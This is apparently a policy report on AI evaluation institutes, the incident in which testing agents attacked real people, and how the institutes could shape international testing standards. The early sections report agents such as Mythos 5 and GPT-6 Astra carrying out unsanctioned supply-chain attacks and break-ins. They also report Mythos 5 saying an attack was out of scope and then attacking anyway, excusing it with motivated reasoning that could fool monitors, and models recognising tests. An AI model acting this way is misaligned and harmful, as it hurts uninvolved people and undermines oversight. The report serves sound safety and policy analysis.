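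If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about one time in 50, but the shared accounts make this calculation unreliable. Even a precise rate would apply only to these two ranges, with open internet access, no filters and partly faulty instructions, so it would not show how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers during ordinary work.

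### Simulations and an analysis of causes

UK AISI next built tests in which no one could get hurt, using a language model to simulate the internet by generating a response to everything the agent does. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the first results from this method, which the institute used before GPT-6 Astra's release. The model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026), compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (ctsd, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The institute had again switched off the cyber filters, which are supposed to block this behaviour.

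In October the institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its work so far, as in the original test, but added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

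After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

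Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse.

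Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. That casts some doubt on the 29.2% figure, since a model that thinks no real people are involved may attack more freely. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it showed more awareness that the researchers might be testing its behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

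Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sound advice, because Mythos 5 made a similar claim about real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested.

### Testing at work, or unsafe testing

UK AISI believes it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, and there is considerable support for that view. The test revealed a danger that had been mostly theoretical, and within about a week the institute published an account that included its own mistakes. It also told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, and contacted other people affected.

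Some developers took longer to find similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic found that one only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

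But UK AISI learned by accident in its July test that agents would attack strangers, and people who had not agreed to take part bore the risk. The institute had already had a warning from an earlier test, described in its cheating report of 21 July. In that test, a model given a faulty, impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which also set off a security alert. Four days after the report came out, agents with open internet access and some faulty instructions began to act against real people.

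The evidence favours the critical reading that the institute was not testing safely in July. The finding was valuable, but staff could have made it in a simulation, as they did in September. AISI says that by 1 October, with help from the NCSC, it had made all three changes it promised: restricting internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run, and reassessing how it designs tasks and test environments. These changes address the known causes, but the institute describes them as only the first phase of the work.

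Other governments have drawn similar lessons. In November Australia's cybersecurity agency published *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to give agents few permissions, use login details that expire quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns.

### Who checks the evaluators

UK AISI announced in August that it planned to have METR review the incident independently, and in October it was sharing the transcripts for the review. METR has the right skills and is outside government, but it works inside Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions, and runs similar tests itself. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations. Anthropic's experience suggests waiting for a fuller search before relying on this finding.

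The other possible reviewers also have conflicts of interest or lack capacity. Anthropic analysed the incident separately and had access to the unredacted transcripts, but it has an interest in how people see its model. The NCSC helped to design the new security measures, so it would be checking some of its own work. Parliamentary committees can ask hard questions but lack the staff to read thousands of pages of agent transcripts. The institute itself depends on the companies' goodwill, which is a good reason to choose a reviewer that does not.

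Security and measurement probably need different reviewers. For security, a government body that had no part in designing the controls could inspect the test environment before a dangerous test and have the power to stop it. For measurement, a second institute could repeat a sample of the tests. The British and American institutes have come close to this with GLM-5.2, and their estimates agreed. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced the Network's first guidance on best practice, which gives members a common starting point. A second institute can easily repeat a test on an open-weight model, but it would need the developer's consent to repeat one on a closed model.

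## Whether the institutes can set international standards

Two institutes can check each other's results only if they run the same test in the same way. A technical standard could set one method for everyone, including private testers and developers. The institutes write much of the material such a standard would need, but they cannot issue international standards or vote in the bodies that do.

### How a standard gains force

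The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A new standard typically takes about three years:

1. A member proposes a subject, and several others agree to supply experts.
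2. A working group of these experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members send comments, and the group revises the text until no important party still firmly objects. ISO calls this consensus, and it does not have to be unanimous.
4. The national bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
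5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

The limit on votes against makes a standard fairly easy to block. If 32 participating members vote and nobody else does, it passes at 24 to 8 but fails at 23 to 9, even though 72% voted in favour.

Contracts and laws give a published standard its force. A hospital that buys an AI system can require the seller to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI. Texas gives companies some protection from liability if they substantially follow NIST's guide to generative AI or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

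European law gives standards the most legal force. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has formally accepted for the AI Act, the authorities must presume that the company complies with the part of the Act the standard covers.

World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Opponents of a stricter national law can therefore cite a lenient international standard against it, which gives governments another reason to care who writes the standards.

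### Who votes where

| Forum | What it produces | Who decides | Where the institutes come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | International standards | National standards bodies with one vote each, including China's | Staff can join their country's delegation as experts |
| Joint Technical Committee 21 (the European bodies CEN and CENELEC) | European standards for the AI Act | National standards bodies, with votes weighted by population | The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, requests the standards and decides whether to accept them |
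| NIST | Voluntary American guidance | NIST, after public comment | CAISI writes much of the guidance on frontier models |
| International Network | Joint tests and shared guidance | Its ten members, by agreement | The institutes do the work |

CAISI and UK AISI can send staff to the national committees that prepare their countries' positions on international standards. Companies, universities and consultants also sit on these committees, and ANSI or BSI casts the country's vote. Lutnick told CAISI to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards, which it can do only by persuading American industry and then other countries.

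The formal route can be slow. The Commission asked the European committee for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties that relied on the standards. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses, such as hiring. For frontier models, the EU relies for now on a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

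### Joint tests and eight points of agreement

The International Network has added no members since its founding in November 2024. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have since set up institutes. None of the four is a member, though Germany is represented indirectly through the EU.

The members started with joint tests. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and learned that small differences in method could change the results. In early 2025, a larger group used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. Both the models' safeguards and the AI systems that graded the answers worked better in some languages than in others.

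The third exercise, which the AI Security Institute announced in July 2025, tested AI agents for risks from leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The testers ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. They mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong when several countries test agents, so they did not rank the models or judge how safe they were. The named participants came from all ten members except the United States.

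In February 2026 the Network turned these lessons into eight points of consensus, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its likely performance in real use.
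- Even testers with little money should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Testers should estimate the uncertainty in their results and make the tests resemble real conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

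Ten governments could agree on this partly because few scientists would object to any of it. The last point is the most useful, as CAISI's Chinese-language results for Kimi K2 Thinking showed.

The members did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how harm would occur, or on how flexible a report template should be. They also wanted more work on what to test when resources are short, how much to publish, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

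### The Seoul meeting

Three members had papers on the last three questions ready for the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, which AISI summarises. France's institute advises testers to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold jailbreak methods and the data used in cyber and weapons tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models, and so encounter both the features and the risks there.

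The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testers who run existing sets of questions and use software, often another AI model, to grade the answers. It gives practical advice on each stage, from choosing a benchmark to finding faults in the results. The advice includes starting with a small trial run, keeping complete logs, and comparing a sample of the automated grades with human judgements. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) made the guidance available to organisations that assess models for Australian governments and businesses.

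The guidance leaves out most of the tests that governments argued about in 2026. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of human uplift such as laboratory trials with novices, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It leaves tests of agents, such as those run on the cyber range The Last Ones, to other documents, though many of its practices apply to agent tests too. It gives no advice on how to interpret results.

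The members reasonably began with the easiest subject and plan to work on agents next. Until they do, the guidance will do little to resolve a disagreement between two institutes about a dangerous model.

### From a British protocol towards European law

Elicitation is a good example of how widely an institute's method can spread. To find the most a model can do, testers try many prompts and settings and keep the ones that work best, but some of these may have worked by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If luck affects each prompt independently, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average.

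UK AISI published a protocol for such experiments in July 2025. A year later the International Network referred testers to it and recommended a version of its main remedy, which is to divide the questions into three sets that do not overlap:

- *Exploratory set*: two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- *Tuning set*: usually 70–80% of the questions, for improving the prompts and settings
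- *Evaluation set*: usually 20–30%, which the tester doesn't look at until the final run

The report includes only the score on the evaluation set. Machine-learning researchers have long divided their data this way, so the institute's contribution was to turn the precaution into a procedure for testing frontier models.

The remedy makes scores less precise because it leaves fewer questions for evaluation. If a benchmark has 100 questions, the evaluation set may have only 25, and a score of 50% then has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with 10 for the full set. The Network acknowledges that the number of questions in a set matters more than its share of the benchmark. But many of the best tests of dangerous skills are small. UK AISI's eight expert-level cyber tasks, for example, are too few to divide into three sets.

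No law requires the three sets, and no ISO standard appears to either. The EU AI Act comes closest, because providers of the riskiest models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Companies that sign the Code of Practice are expected to use state-of-the-art elicitation and run valid, reproducible evaluations.

Someone has to decide what counts as the state of the art, and the Network's guidance is an obvious source. If the AI Office used it to judge a developer's tests, a voluntary British method would gain legal weight in Europe without an ISO vote. As a member of the Network, the EU would already have helped to agree that guidance.

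### American guidance, mostly in draft

The Network took even more from NIST. Its guidance refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's document on automated benchmark tests, more often than to any other source. In July 2026 the guidance still linked to the first public draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

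Other American documents are at different stages. The old US AI Safety Institute wrote guidelines for developers on managing the risk of deliberate misuse of their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists a second draft, which was open for comment until March 2025. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a published report by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on the statistics of benchmark tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for building tests suited to an organisation's own purposes instead of relying on a general benchmark. Comments closed in October 2026.

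Besides its draft on uplift and its joint practices for AI agents, CAISI has a project on agents that act on behalf of users. NIST wants these agents to operate securely and work with one another, which would require agreed technical formats as well as safety tests. Companies have a commercial reason to agree on formats, so standards for agents may come sooner than standards for testing dangerous abilities.

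NIST has one project aimed directly at the international committee, called *zero drafts*. NIST writes an early text with public comments, then offers it to a standards body as a starting point. In 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on testing AI, which it wants to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards. The process lets people comment who can't afford to attend committee meetings, and it could shorten the slow early stages of writing a standard. It would also let American officials propose the initial structure of the text, which is a milder and more realistic form of influence than dominance.

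NIST also launched a testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). A division separate from CAISI runs it. Developers volunteer models to be tested on data that outside organisations supply and nobody else can see, which keeps the answers out of the models' training data.

The platform launched with three tests and results from one model, according to the road map from NIST (2026). The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tests and to publish a leaderboard, but how fast it does so will depend on its capacity and on who takes part. If it works, the platform could give testers a neutral way to compare models, though it does not yet cover the national-security risks that CAISI studies.

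### Inspect, a standard by use

A method can also become standard because everyone uses the same software. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing models, in spring 2024. A tester gives it a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model, handles errors and records each step. Because testers share the code, they no longer make dozens of small decisions separately, and one institute can rerun another's test.

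UK AISI has added tools around it, including one that runs agents in sealed environments and another that searches transcripts for behaviour such as cheating. A newer tool, optstop, saves money by stopping a test where the result is already precise. In June 2026 the institute published an Engineering Playbook that explains how the parts fit together. UK AISI suggests that other organisations can use the playbook's five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". The title of Ghosh (2026), *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, indicates that the institute worked on reproducibility in September with EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study evaluations.

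Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Inspect's users include testers in the United States. They think it could become the standard for public bodies, non-profits, private testing firms and AI developers if the British government keeps supporting it. New firms would save the cost of building their own software, and British firms would have an advantage because local staff already know Inspect.

Inspect is probably the closest any institute has come to setting an international standard, and it needed no vote. But shared software makes only part of a test the same, so two testers using Inspect can reach different conclusions if their tasks, token budgets and prompts differ. A fault in the code could also affect many countries' results at once, so it is good that the Network also names Moonshot, a Singaporean alternative.

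### Practices for developers

Guidance for testers imposes few requirements on the companies that build frontier models. On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. UK AISI explained its part in this on 12 October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because dangers now appear while a model is still in development.

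The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It has useful experience, including from its own mistakes in the July incident. A company might accept advice on monitoring agents more readily from people who have had to fix the same problem. But companies could drop these practices as easily as they revised their own safety frameworks.

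American companies may prefer to write the rules themselves. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the September accord between the White House and leading developers as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considers it positive in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Sam Altman wants a US-led standard-setting forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body, as CEPA reports. If such a standard emerged, British advice would compete with a text that the companies had helped to write and their government had endorsed.

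### Washington, the middle powers and China

CAISI has instructions to resist burdensome foreign rules, which could conflict with its scientific work in the Network. When the Network published its points of consensus, NIST announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for "gold-standard measurement science".

National delegations commonly defend their industries, and so far CAISI seems to have put the science first. It hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied the draft that the Network built on. The Network's guidance cites the EU's Code of Practice as an example of what evaluations should demonstrate, so the instruction has not kept European rules out of shared documents. But the guidance sets no limits and imposes no duties, so CAISI had little to resist. A harder case would be a proposed international standard that specified when developers should stop, or one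 that the EU planned to enforce.

Britain has meanwhile built up a set of agreements with other institutes and governments:

- *France, February 2024*: a partnership with Inria, the national institute for computer science
- *United States, April 2024*: joint tests, shared research and access to models, and exchanges of staff
- *Canada, May 2024*: a partnership between the two institutes
- *Australia, May 2026*: work on best practice in evaluation, and shared research findings
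- *Germany, June 2026*: a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI

In April 2026, Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that she wanted to help shape a technology dominated by the United States and China. Reuters reports that she did not want this to weaken Britain's relationship with Washington. The strategy makes some sense in the standards committee SC 42, where Britain and these three countries have four votes in total and the United States has one. It helps less with testing, because French or Canadian partners can't provide early access to closed American models.

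China is outside the Network, but it votes in SC 42 and can propose standards there. It is also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House thinks China intends the organization to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms. Xi also called for AI to stay under human control, which Western institutes want too. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

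Most countries have no institute. They can join SC 42 through their national standards bodies, but a vote is of little use to a government that has nobody to judge a draft standard on testing AI agents. Kenya is the only African member of the Network. Countries outside the Network can use Inspect and the Network's guidance for free, though they had no say in either. China's new organisation may appeal to these countries simply because it invites them to take part, so the Network would be wise to offer them training and a place in its joint tests before asking them to support its methods.

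### Whether the methods are ready

Supporters think the institutes have practical testing experience that standards committees lack. Committee members can agree that developers should test models thoroughly, but few have run a cyber range or read thousands of transcripts. CEPA considers UK AISI the best place to get an independent appraisal in the next crisis. It worries that companies will face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government writes its own standards. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, finds growing agreement across countries that today's evaluations fall short and that governments must act promptly.

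The most obvious objection is that standards take too long to develop. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 200-fold (2^(36/4.7)) in the three years that an ISO standard typically takes. A standard that named particular tests would be out of date before anyone could apply it.

Large companies also have an advantage in committees because they can pay experts to attend for years. NIST's open consultations are easier for others to join, though NIST decides what to do with the comments. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil-rights groups praised the benchmark draft and asked for a broader version. Princeton researchers presented their work on whether AI agents behave reliably in the same consultation, through Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*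 (2026). The Network's guidance later referred testers to research on that subject.

A more fundamental objection is that the science is too young. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature". A strict standard would constrain the forum's member companies, so they have an interest in waiting, but the institutes' own experience supports their view. Written and laboratory tests of biological risk produced widely different results, and UK AISI had to rethink its cyber tests after agents attacked real people. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

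These objections are strong against a standard that fixes the tasks or the passing score, but much weaker against one that covers how testers report their work. A standard could require every report to give the token budget, the number of attempts, the exact model version and whether the model's safeguards were on, while leaving testers free to choose all four. Readers need this information because the token budget alone can greatly change a result.

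Such a standard would also stay useful as models improve. It could start from the Network's guidance, and the United States would have little reason to object because the standard would not restrict which models companies may release. Governments would still have to decide how much danger is too much. That decision belongs with legislatures because the engineers and company delegates on a standards committee do not answer to voters.
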